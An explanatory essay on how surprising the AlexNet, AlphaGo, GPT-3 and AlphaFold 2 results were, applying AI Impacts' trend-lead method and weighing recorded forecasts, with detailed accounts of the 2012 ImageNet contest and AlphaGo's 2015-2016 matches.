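# The 2012 deep learning breakthrough compared with AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 as AI surprises

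## Four results and how to measure a surprise

AlexNet, AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 are artificial-intelligence systems that produced some of the field's best-known results between 2012 and 2020. AlexNet labelled photographs, AlphaGo played the board game Go, GPT-3 generated text and AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins. People often describe all four as surprises, but a result that was surprising in one way may have been ordinary in another.

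Each system is a neural network or has neural networks at its core. A neural network is a program made of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers coming into it by adjustable weights, also called parameters, adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer. To train a network, a computer runs it on an example, computes a number called the loss, which is higher when the output is worse, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many times. A network with many layers is "deep", hence the name deep learning. Builders can scale up a network by giving it more parameters, more training data or more calculation during training, which researchers call compute.

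### The four results

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest, begun in 2010, in which programs named the object in a photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) explains that with more than a million images, the organisers could give each only one label. A program allowed one answer might say "apple" for a picture labelled "strawberry" and be marked wrong, even if the picture contained both. So the organisers let each program give five answers. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which none of the five matches the label. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered AlexNet and had a top-5 error of 16.4%, while the next best team had 26.2%. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012)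 describes a network with 60 million parameters, trained on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once.

Go has simple rules and is played on a 19-by-19 board. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) attributes its difficulty for computers to the enormous number of possible continuations and the difficulty of judging who is ahead in a given position. DeepMind, a Google company, built AlphaGo with a neural network for each problem. A policy network narrowed the search to a few promising moves, and a value network shortened it by estimating the winner without playing a line out (*AlphaGo tutorial slides*). AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5-0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4-1 in March 2016.

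Dan ranks and Elo ratings both measure strength at Go. Dan ranks are grades, with one scale for strong amateurs and another, from 1 to 9, for professionals. Elo ratings are calculated from wins and losses, and the gap between two players' ratings gives the share of games each should win. Under the usual formula, a player rated *d* points lower should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the games, or about one in four at a gap of 200 points and one in eleven at 400.

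GPT-3, which OpenAI published in May 2020, is a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to interpret. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely continuations. Lower is better for both measures. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text that predates the modern internet and so is unlikely to be in the training data. The previous best result for a model tested without special preparation for that collection was 35.8.

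"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also showed that GPT-3 could perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Researchers had usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning, which means further training on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead placed solved examples, typically 10 to 100, before a new question and let the model continue the text, without changing any of its weights.

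AlphaFold 2, also from DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional shape into which a protein's chain of amino acids folds. Determining one such shape by experiment can take months or years. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe a network that takes in the order of the amino acids and the sequences of related proteins, and computes the positions of all the atoms heavier than hydrogen. They entered it in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose shapes nobody has yet published, and the assessors do not know which team sent which prediction.

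Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who belonged to the assessment team that year, explain the score GDT_TS in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021). The assessors lay the predicted structure over the measured one and compare the position of one particular carbon atom in each amino acid. They calculate the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) of the right place, then average the four percentages. A prediction with 60, 80, 95 and 100 percent within the four distances would score 83.75. Very roughly, a score of 20 means a largely random model, 50 means the overall fold is right, and above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4.

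### What "surprise" can mean

People may call a result a surprise for any of three reasons. The first is that its score is far above the trend in earlier scores. The second is that informed people did not expect it. This depends on whose expectations we consider, because insiders (the people who work on the problem) may foresee what the public does not, and the winning team normally knows its result before its rivals do. The third is that it draws a sudden reaction, either from other researchers who adopt or copy the method (the field response) or from the press, investors, governments and the public (the outside response).

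An invented contest shows how a result can be a surprise by one measure but not by the others. Suppose that programs compete each year to transcribe handwritten letters, and that over ten years the winner's share of correctly read words has risen from 50% to 60%, one point a year. This year's winner reads 80%, which breaks the trend by making twenty years of progress in one. But the organisers had announced a huge new collection of training letters the year before, and every team had written down a guess close to 80%. Afterwards the teams go on much as before, and no newspaper carries the story.

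Suppose instead that the winner reads 61% after most of the teams had declared the method exhausted and predicted no gain. The experts were wrong, but the score is exactly on the trend and nobody outside the contest notices. Or suppose that the winner reads 61%, as every team had predicted, and its makers then put the program on the web for free. Only the reaction is sudden in this case, with a million people using the program within a month and three large firms already working on copies.

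### AI Impacts' method

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, developed a measure for breaks in a trend. It collected historical cases to judge how likely AI is to advance in jumps. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) defines a discontinuity as progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it in years. A result's trend lead is the number of years by which it came early.

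AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* sets out the calculation. The researcher chooses a metric and collects its past record values. From these comes the earlier rate of progress, usually as a constant amount per year (a linear trend) or a constant percentage (an exponential one). The researcher then takes the progress between the last record and the new result, divides it by the earlier rate to find how many years it would have taken at the old pace, and subtracts the years that really passed. For a linear trend:

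trend lead = (new value − last value) / earlier rate − years since the last value

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the trend lead is 95 years.

Because of the subtraction, a metric that stands still for a century and then makes up the whole century's expected progress in one step has a trend lead of zero, however dramatic the step looks to people used to the standstill.

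AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten years or more "substantial" and one of a hundred years or more "large", so the 95-year discontinuity in the example is substantial and just short of large. Both thresholds are arbitrary round numbers. AI Impacts also judges whether a discontinuity is "robust", meaning that the new point clearly departs from an established trend. If the earlier points are few or scattered, many different lines fit them about equally well, so a new point that misses one of those lines is weak evidence of a jump. A researcher judged robustness case by case, without a formula, which makes it a more informative label than the other two but also a more subjective one.

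### Choices that change the answer

The first step in measuring a surprise is to choose a metric. AI Impacts found that nuclear weapons were about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive. They did not clearly represent progress in energy per dollar, though the evidence on cost is weak. Both metrics are reasonable. A researcher who tries enough metrics will probably find one that jumps, so a lead over the trend means more when the metric was already standard in the field before the result.

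The assumed shape of the curve can matter as much. The SS *Great Eastern* was a nineteenth-century steamship far bigger than any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no long record of ship sizes in general, so it used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in. If one assumes exponential growth, the *Great Eastern* came around 400 years early. A hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage growth rate keeps rising, also fits the warship data. Against that curve, the ship came 11 or 13 years early, depending on how one measures size.

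Scores that are percentages have a version of the same problem. In *AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition** the researchers argue that an error rate is unlikely to fall in a straight line, since going from 50% wrong to 49% should be easier than halving an error of 2%. They therefore also tried the logarithm of the error and its reciprocal (one divided by the error), and for AlexNet the lead stayed below ten years every time. The handwriting contest shows how far the three can diverge. Its error fell from 50% to 40% in ten years and then to 20% in one:

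| How one measures the error | Progress in the earlier ten years | Progress in the final year | Trend lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 10 points | 20 points | 19 years |
| Logarithm of the error | a cut of one fifth | a cut of one half | 30 years |
| Reciprocal of the error | from 2 to 2.5 | from 2.5 to 5 | 49 years |

A short earlier record also makes a surprise harder to measure. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier points, but two points give only a rate and can't show whether the trend is straight or curved. The ImageNet contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, and AI Impacts calls the shape of its earlier curve "entirely ambiguous". Those two years also used different tests, since the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011, according to Russakovsky and colleagues. In a short record, a single slow year can greatly change the rate. If the handwriting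 contest had been only a year old, and the winner had gained half a point in that year, the same jump from 60% to 80% would have a lead of 39 years instead of 19.

When a record is long, the researcher has to decide where the relevant trend begins. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and improved steeply afterwards, its average rate over the whole century is very low, and almost any later result would look early by comparison. AI Impacts would normally start the trend in 1967. Its rule of thumb is to wait for two fast steps in a row before accepting that the pace of progress has changed.

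All of these calculations compare a result with the progress expected by its date. One can also compare it with the input-adjusted trend, which is the progress expected from the hardware, data, money and staff that went into it. Suppose that in the handwriting contest the training data had grown about threefold over the ten years in which accuracy rose by ten points, and that this year's winner used ten times as much data as the last. If each tripling of the data still adds ten points, a tenfold increase should add roughly twenty, which is what the winner gained. The result is therefore 19 years early by the calendar but in line with the input-adjusted trend.

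GPT-3 is an example. It had ten times as many parameters as any earlier language model of its type, so a chart of model size shows an abrupt step. But Brown and colleagues also plotted loss against training compute, extended an earlier curve by another two orders of magnitude, and found only a slight departure from it, if any. The right comparison depends on the question. Predicting when a capability will arrive requires the trend over calendar time, because a sudden willingness to spend can bring the date forward. The input-adjusted trend is the right one for judging whether the designers had a better idea than their predecessors.

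### Forecasts and recollections

One can learn what people expected by asking them afterwards or by looking for what they wrote beforehand. Most accounts of famous results rely on asking afterwards. Discover's *Go, Go AlphaGo*, which appeared after the match against Lee Sedol, says experts had ruled out such a win in 2016 and considered even 2030 optimistic, but it doesn't name the experts or give dates or odds for their forecasts. Lupas and colleagues write that "no one" was prepared for AlphaFold 2's performance. Their account is stronger evidence because they watched the contest from the inside, but "no one" can hardly include DeepMind's own team, which had presumably tested the program on known structures before entering it.

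Recollections are unreliable evidence of surprise because the people giving them already know how things turned out. Some will feel that they saw the result coming. Others, who have a dramatic story to tell or a result to praise, may remember more astonishment than they felt at the time. A reader cannot tell how large either error is.

A forecast recorded beforehand has a date, and its author cannot reword it to fit the outcome. If it also gives a probability, we can work out how surprising the result was to the forecaster. For example, someone who put the chance of a score above 80% at one in twenty was more surprised by it than someone who put it at one in three. With many such forecasts, we can check whether events that people gave a one-in-twenty chance happened about one time in twenty.

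Published opinions fall somewhere in between. Shortly before GPT-3 appeared, another group argued in print that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward". They were referring to LAMBADA, a test in which a program has to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues quote this and report that GPT-3, given no worked examples, beat the previous record on that test by eight percentage points. The opinion is good evidence that some informed people did not expect much from scale. But it gave no number or deadline, so it is hard to say how far off they were, and it doesn't show how many others agreed. Recorded forecasts don't show how many others agreed either, since they cover only what the participants believed about the question as it was worded.

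## AlexNet and the ImageNet contest of 2012

The winning program in the first ImageNet contest, in 2010, had a top-5 error of 28.2%. The 2011 winner had 25.8%, and AlexNet won in 2012 with 16.4%. Russakovsky and colleagues, who include the contest's organisers, also report errors of 11.7% for the 2013 winner and 6.7% for the 2014 winner.

### The 2012 contest

The organisers presented that year's results in a set of slides, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012). Contestants had 1,281,167 labelled images for training, between 732 and 1,300 for each of the 1,000 categories, and had to label 100 new images per category. On average, the submitted programs missed 0.2% of the geysers but 88% of the ladles. The categories included 130 kinds of dog and dog-like animal, many of which most people could not tell apart.

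ImageNet (2012), the project behind the contest, released the training images on 16 June and the test images on 10 July. It accepted entries until 30 September and held a workshop on the results on 12 October, at a computer vision conference in Florence. Six teams appear in ImageNet's published ranking for the main task, with AlexNet under its team name, SuperVision:

| Team | Institution | Best top-5 error |
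|---|---|---|
| SuperVision | University of Toronto | 15.3% (16.4% with the contest's training images only) |
| ISI | University of Tokyo | 26.2% |
| OXFORD_VGG | University of Oxford | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Xerox Research Centre Europe and INRIA | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | University of Amsterdam | 29.6% |
| LEAR-XRCE | INRIA and Xerox Research Centre Europe | 34.5% |

AlexNet finished about ten percentage points ahead of the second, third and fourth teams, which were less than one point apart. According to ImageNet's later analysis, it beat the runner-up in nearly every category, so its lead did not come from a few easy groups of pictures. The Toronto team also won the second task, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. Its error was 34.2% using only the contest's images, against 50.0% for Oxford. The Tokyo team won the third task, telling breeds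 of dog apart, and the Toronto team does not appear in that ranking.

### How AlexNet worked

The five losing teams all worked in two stages. First, a program turned each photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, using rules that researchers had designed. One common rule, SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes within a small patch of the picture. Another procedure then summarises the patches from the whole picture in a single list, called a Fisher vector. Oxford's Fisher vectors had about 135,000 numbers. Only the second stage used the labelled examples. Most teams used them to fit a linear classifier, which gives every number in the list a weight for each category, adds up the weighted numbers and picks the categories with the highest totals.

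The Toronto team consisted of two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, and their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Their network took in the raw colour values of the pixels and learned all its weights through training, with no hand-designed first stage.

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which means that its early layers consist of small filters. Each of the 96 filters in the first layer is a grid of weights covering 11 by 11 pixels. The computer places the grid over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. It then shifts the grid four pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image. Because it uses the same weights at every position, a convolutional layer needs far fewer weights than a fully connected layer, in which every unit has its own connection to every pixel. After training, some of the first-layer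 filters responded to edges at particular angles and others to blobs of colour. Four more convolutional layers each apply filters to the output of the layer before, and three fully connected layers turn the result into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

Researchers had studied networks of this general kind since the 1980s, but one with 60 million weights was hard to train, partly because training took so long. Krizhevsky and colleagues shortened training by having each unit pass on its input if it was positive and zero otherwise. A small test network with such units reached a given error in a sixth as many passes through the data as one using the smooth curve that earlier researchers had used. The team also wrote fast code for graphics processors, and the full network trained in five to six days on two cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each.

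The other difficulty was overfitting. A network with so many weights can fit the peculiarities of its 1.2 million training images and then do badly on new ones. To reduce this, the team trained it on random crops and mirror images of the pictures, which multiplied the number of examples by 2,048, though many were nearly identical. They also used dropout, a recent technique that switches off a random half of the units in two of the layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others.

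The lead seems to have come mostly from a different method and from using cheap hardware well. Money does not explain it. All the teams had the same contest images, and Hsu (2025), a curator at the Computer History Museum, writes in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that the machine with the two cards was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. The teams' descriptions are not detailed enough to compare how much computing they used, so nobody can draw a proper input-adjusted trend from them.

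### Why there are two winning scores

The 16.4% and 15.3% belong to two entries by the same team. A single network had an error of 18.2% on the validation images, a separate set that contestants could use to check their programs. Krizhevsky and colleagues reduced the error to 16.4% by training five similar networks and averaging their predictions, which cancels some of the individual networks' mistakes.

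For the other entry, they first trained two networks on ImageNet's whole autumn 2011 collection, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories, then trained them further on the contest's images. Averaging these two with the first five gave 15.3%.

Krizhevsky and colleagues put the 15.3% in the abstract of their paper, and many later accounts repeat it. The 16.4% is better for comparing AlexNet with rivals and earlier years, because it depends only on training images that every contestant had. The choice matters little, since even the single network was eight percentage points ahead of the Tokyo team, which had combined several classifiers.

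### The trend lead

By AI Impacts' method, AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend, based on the winning error rates from 2010 to 2012. The error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, or 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet then cut it by another 9.4 points. At the earlier rate, that drop would have taken 9.4 / 2.4 = 3.9 years, which is 2.9 years longer than the one year it took.

If one uses the logarithm of the error, equal percentage cuts count as equal progress. The cut from 2010 to 2011 was 8.5%, and the cut from 2011 to 2012 was 36%. The number of years of old progress in AlexNet's step is

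ln(25.8 / 16.4) / ln(28.2 / 25.8) = 0.453 / 0.089 = 5.1

which gives a lead of 4.1 years. With the reciprocal of the error, the earlier step was 1/25.8 − 1/28.2 = 0.0033 and AlexNet's was 1/16.4 − 1/25.8 = 0.0222. The second is 6.7 times the first, so the lead is 5.7 years. AI Impacts rounds the three results to 3, 4 and 6 years. In other words, if progress had continued at its old pace, the contest would have reached 16.4% in about 2015, 2016 or 2018 instead of 2012.

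None of the three leads amounts to a substantial discontinuity, and all of them rest on a single year-on-year change. The random choice of test images matters little, because with 100,000 images it would typically shift an error of around 25% by little more than a tenth of a percentage point. The 2011 winner's score matters more, because the whole trend depends on it. If that winner had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's lead would be 7.8 years on the raw error and 14.2 on the reciprocal, which would count as substantial. If it had scored 24.6%, these leads would be 1.3 and 2.9 years.

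One can avoid the changes in categories and pictures between contests by comparing programs on a single test. The organisers had published the correct labels for the 2010 test images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues ran their network on them. The 2010 winner had an error of 28.2% on this test, the best method published since then had 25.7%, and their network had 17.0%. They also give the top-1 error, which allows a program only one guess: 47.1%, 45.7% and 37.5%. If the middle result came one year after the first and one year before the last, the leads for both measures can stand beside those from the contest:

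| Results compared | Lead on raw error | Lead on logarithm | Lead on reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest winners, with AlexNet at 16.4% | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| Contest winners, with AlexNet at 15.3% | 3.4 years | 4.9 years | 7.1 years |
| Top-5 error on the 2010 test | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 4.8 years |
| Top-1 error on the 2010 test | 4.9 years | 5.6 years | 6.4 years |

The leads range from about two and a half to seven years. This agreement is some reassurance that the result does not depend on the changes to the test, though every row still has only one earlier step.

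AlexNet's rivals may have seen the trend differently. Without AlexNet, the Tokyo team would have won in 2012 with an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the winning score of 2011. The test images were new, so the small difference means little, and some teams did report progress, including the Amsterdam group, whose error on the validation images was about 8% lower than that of its 2011 system. Still, the best score from hand-designed features had not improved. AlexNet's ten-point lead would have looked larger to someone expecting another year without improvement than it does in the trend calculation.

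The winning error fell by another 29% in 2013 and 43% in 2014, compared with 8.5% in the year before AlexNet. If progress had returned to 8.5% a year after AlexNet, the best error in 2014 would have been 13.7%, about twice the real figure. So AlexNet looks more like the first step of a faster trend than a single jump. By 2014 the winner was 12 years ahead of the old rate, although no single contest had produced a lead of ten years.

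AlexNet also beat an informal human benchmark. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports a median error rate of 19% for five untrained people who labelled ImageNet pictures with five guesses per picture. AlexNet was the first contest entry to do better. The figure is only a rough guide, because the five were mostly friends of the researchers and worked for as long as their patience lasted. A person who had practised on the categories had an error rate of 5.1%, and a network did slightly better than that in 2015.

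### Who expected it

The evidence about expectations comes from what the teams built, what researchers told a reporter that autumn, and what some of them recalled years later.

The entries are the best record of what the rivals believed in 2012. The other five teams, which included experienced groups from Oxford, Tokyo, Amsterdam and France, all worked on improving hand-designed features, and none mentioned a neural network in its method description. This does not prove that they thought a network would fail, since some may have had nobody who could program one for graphics processors.

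Krizhevsky and colleagues described the doubts more sharply in a preface to the 2017 reprint of their paper. They recalled that most vision researchers thought a program needed careful design by people who understood the task, and that labelled examples alone would never be enough. As evidence, they wrote that a leading vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, on the grounds that a neural network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Having won the argument, they had some reason to exaggerate the opposition, but their account fits the methods the other teams chose.

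The Toronto group expected much more from neural networks. Hsu writes that Sutskever believed their performance would improve with more data and saw ImageNet as a chance to test this. In 2011, Sutskever persuaded Krizhevsky to train a network on it. Krizhevsky then spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network until it beat its competitors. Hsu's 2025 account relies partly on the participants, since Hinton reviewed the text and Krizhevsky supplied clarifications.

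The winners, Krizhevsky and colleagues, made a similar point in their 2012 paper, writing that their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Their workshop slides contain the line "More data = good". Neither document contains a forecast of the contest score, and the team already had good results when it wrote them. The team also did most of its experiments on the 2010 test, for which it had the correct labels, so it could compare its network directly with the best published error of 25.7%. The size of the lead was therefore probably much less surprising to the team in Toronto than to people at the workshop in Florence.

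### Warnings from speech and smaller contests

People outside the Toronto group also had some evidence that deep learning could work. Hsu writes that Hinton's students had begun to train networks on graphics processors by the late 2000s, and that their first successes came in speech recognition. Markoff (2012) reported in a New York Times article, *Scientists See Promise in Deep-Learning Programs*, that Apple's Siri already used deep learning through a speech recognition service from Nuance.

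Markoff also cites Richard Rashid, the head of Microsoft's research organisation, who said that new speech software using deep learning made 30% fewer errors than earlier models. The old software got one word in four or five wrong, and the new software got one in seven or eight wrong. The 30% figure fits the smallest improvement in those ranges, since going from one in five to one in seven is a cut of 29%. Rashid called the improvement the most dramatic change in accuracy since 1979.

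He demonstrated the software in October 2012, the same month as the ImageNet workshop, so his figures came too late for the other contestants to use as a warning. The earlier speech successes came early enough, and they showed that deep networks could beat well-developed older systems on a practical task. A vision researcher might have asked whether the same would happen with photographs, but there was also room for doubt, because speech results do not show how well a network will distinguish a thousand kinds of object.

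Some of the warnings came from image recognition itself. Dan Cireşan and others at a Swiss laboratory trained a convolutional network called DanNet on graphics processors, and in 2011 it won four image recognition contests. One of the Swiss group's programs identified 99.46% of German traffic signs correctly, while the best of 32 people managed 99.22%. Hsu thinks these wins didn't change the field because the collections of images were small. Traffic signs are also much easier to recognize than ladles, since signs of one type are all meant to look the same.

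In the summer of 2012, Jeff Dean of Google and Andrew Ng of Stanford tested a large neural network on ImageNet pictures of 20,000 kinds of object, many more than the contest had. It was right only 15.8% of the time, but Markoff reports that this was 70% better than the most advanced earlier system. The test came a few months before the contest results, so a well-informed person could have expected a neural network to enter the contest and do well, though a ten-point margin would have been much harder to predict.

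### How the field responded

The first reactions were mixed. According to Hsu, veteran vision researchers at the Florence meeting were not convinced, while LeCun, who also attended, called the result a turning point. LeCun had worked on convolutional networks for decades, so he was hardly neutral.

The organisers' slides from the same workshop are fairly restrained and do not present the result as the end of the older methods. Under the heading of promising techniques, Deng and colleagues list one method for each year of the contest, with convolutional networks for 2012 below Fisher vectors for 2011. On the next slide, they ask whether to hold a contest in 2013 at all. The slides are limited evidence because they leave out what the speakers said aloud.

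Deep convolutional networks became the norm in the contest within a year. In 2012, one of the six ranked teams in the main task used one. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries used them in 2013, and that "almost all" teams did in 2014. Krizhevsky and colleagues recalled in 2017 that the vision community had switched "over the next year or two".

Neural networks were slower to overtake older methods at object detection than at naming the main object in a photograph. Detection requires a program to find the objects in a picture and mark where they are. For the 2013 contest, ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* lists a detection score of 0.196 (higher is better) for an entry that used hand-designed features and 0.194 for one with a convolutional network from New York University.

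Other researchers could easily follow AlexNet's approach because the contest gave them a common test for checking its results, the hardware was affordable, and the Toronto team published its code for running convolutional networks on graphics processors. The Computer History Museum released AlexNet's exact source code only in March 2025, after five years of negotiations with Google, but researchers had long since written their own versions from the paper.

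### How industry and the press responded

Google owned the code because it had bought DNNresearch, the company of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, in March 2013, five months after the workshop. The previous November, Hinton had told Markoff that his group had decided early on "not to make money out of this" but to spread the method to everybody.

The sale shows how much Google valued the team, but industry's interest in deep learning began before AlexNet. Microsoft had its new speech software by then, and Google was already using deep learning to read addresses in its Street View pictures. Having seen the method work elsewhere, these companies probably found the ImageNet result easier to believe. In 2017, Krizhevsky and colleagues named Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu among the companies that were widely using deep networks for vision.

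The press was slower to notice AlexNet, even when writing about ImageNet and deep learning. On 19 November 2012, more than five weeks after the workshop, the New York Times published *For Web Images, Creating New Technology to Seek and Find* (2012), an article about the ImageNet database. It covers the people who labelled the pictures and the Google experiment of that summer, but not the contest result. Two days later, Steed (2012) relayed the same story on a computing research blog in *Developing New Ways to Search for Web Images*.

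Markoff's article on deep learning followed on 23 November and made the front page of the printed paper. He described "startling gains" in vision, speech and drug design, and quoted LeCun, who said that such a jump in accuracy was "very rare indeed". Markoff did not mention the ImageNet victory, but he reported that Hinton's students had won a different contest in October. It was run for the drug company Merck, and programs had to predict which molecules might make effective drugs. The students had entered at the last minute and knew nothing specific about how the molecules bind to their targets. Anthony Goldbloom, whose company organised the contest, called the result "breathtaking" because nobody would have expected deep learning to win with so little data.

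## AlphaGo and the Go matches of 2015 and 2016

AlphaGo used convolutional networks, the same kind of network as AlexNet. Silver and colleagues, who included Ilya Sutskever of the AlexNet team, trained the networks to read the Go board as a 19-by-19 image. They combined these networks with a search method that other Go programs had used for nearly a decade.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

A chess program looks ahead by listing its possible moves, the replies to each move and so on, then scoring the positions it reaches. Neither step works well in Go, where a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and the value of a stone depends on the stones around it.

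Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), in *Go-bot, Go*, explain how programmers got round both problems with Monte Carlo tree search. The program plays many random games to the end from the current position and counts how often each possible move leads to a win. If it wins 73% of the random games that begin with one move and 54% of those that begin with another, it ranks the first move higher. As the search continues, the program devotes more of its games to the promising moves and builds a tree of positions.

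AlphaGo still used tree search, but trained networks guided it. DeepMind first trained a 13-layer policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. The network learned to predict the human player's next move and was right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other research group.

DeepMind then had a copy of this network play earlier versions of itself, adjusting its weights after each batch of games to make winning moves more likely. The improved copy won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. Finally, DeepMind trained the value network to predict the winner from a single position. DeepMind used 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, because a network trained on whole human games had memorised their results. That network's error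 was about twice as large on new positions as on those it had trained on.

During a match, AlphaGo repeatedly followed a path through the tree, choosing at each step the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *u*, where *u* is proportional to *P* / (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the policy network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. If *P* is 0.4, the bonus *u* is proportional to 0.4 at first and to 0.1 after three tries. The search therefore begins with moves that a strong human might play and abandons those that turn out badly. When AlphaGo reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one fast game played to the end. It then updated *Q* for every move leading to that position. When its time was up, it played the move it had tried most often.

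### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

AlphaGo played Fan Hui from 5 to 9 October 2015, winning all five formal games and three of five faster, informal games. DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016, and hardly anyone outside the company knew before then that a program had beaten a professional without a handicap.

Fan was a 2-dan professional, far below the best players in the world. On the day of the announcement, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's developers, told a mailing list of Go programmers that the match against Lee Sedol would show whether the program was "stronger than any human". DeepMind had five months between the two matches to improve the program.

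The second match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth. In *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), Demis Hassabis called the result a milestone reached a decade early. He was DeepMind's chief executive, so he had a reason to stress how early it came.

### The earlier trend

For most of its history, computer Go was very weak. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that in 1998 strong players could still beat a program after giving it 25 to 30 handicap stones, which are free moves for the weaker side at the start of the game. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for a difference of roughly one dan. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, made programs stronger and let them benefit from faster computers, which had barely helped the older methods.

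The program Zen shows how quickly Go programs then improved. Leitl (2012), in *Zen19 is now at 5-dan in Go*, relays a table of its rank on KGS: 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in early 2012. He also relays that in 1997 John Tromp, an amateur of about 1 dan, bet that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. Tromp won the bet in 2010, four games to none, but lost a new match to Zen in January 2012, three games to one.

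Progress slowed after that. Zen reached 6 dan in 2012 in games with 15 seconds per move, and Silver and colleagues still list 6 dan as the highest KGS rank for both Zen and its main rival, Crazy Stone, in 2015. Zen beat a top professional with four handicap stones in March 2012, and Crazy Stone beat another with the same handicap in early 2014. Schaeffer and colleagues, who had worked on a Go program, wrote in July 2014 that progress had been slower for several years. They expected programs to match the best humans "eventually" but gave no date. In October 2015, the month AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Zen lost 3-1 to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur.

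By then, neural networks had begun to change the field. Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, wrote on his blog the day after the January announcement that AlphaGo was "very impressive, but not surprising". He pointed to two papers from December 2014, one of them by DeepMind, in which networks chose reasonable moves without any search. DeepMind's network predicted 55% of expert moves but was weak on its own, winning 11% of its games against Pachi. Irpan thought the obvious next step was to combine such a network with tree search without making the program too slow. He wrote this after hearing the result, so the path may have seemed clearer to him than it had been in 2014, but the papers had been public for more than a year before the announcement.

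Other programmers were already using neural networks. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, Brundage (2016) describes one such program, Facebook's darkfmcts3, which reached a solid 5 dan, two or three dan higher than a few months earlier. An experimental version of Zen, which reportedly also used neural networks, briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016.

### Dates that people predicted

Several people had estimated when a program would beat the best humans:

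| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast | Expected year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshi Yamashita, who extrapolated past progress | 2011 | four years | 2015 |
| Nick Bostrom, philosopher | 2014 | about a decade, at one dan a year | about 2024 |
| Rémi Coulom, author of Crazy Stone | 2014 | maybe ten years | about 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who built a leading poker program | early 2015 | five years at most | 2020 or earlier |

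If the match against Lee Sedol counts as the predicted event, Yamashita's prediction was one year too early, and those of Bostrom and Coulom were about eight years too late. The match fell within Bowling's upper limit.

Yamashita made his forecast when Zen was improving fastest. Brundage thinks Yamashita would probably have predicted a later date if he had made the forecast again around 2015. His accuracy may therefore be partly luck, since the programs he was following slowed down and a different one reached the target. In *Computers reach 5d on KGS*, a discussion among Go players, one player called the programs' progress "stunning" but still guessed that superhuman play was ten years off.

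Bostrom wrote in his book *Superintelligence* that if programs kept gaining about one dan a year, they might beat the world champion in about a decade. Coulom added that he did not like to make predictions. He gave his estimate before the two papers of December 2014, so it does not show what he believed when AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

Coulom's ten-year forecast became the usual evidence that experts were surprised. Brundage objects that nobody had surveyed experts properly, and that he and others had publicly called Coulom too pessimistic before the result came out. He also cites Alex Champandard, who recalled that game-AI experts at a meeting about a year earlier had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

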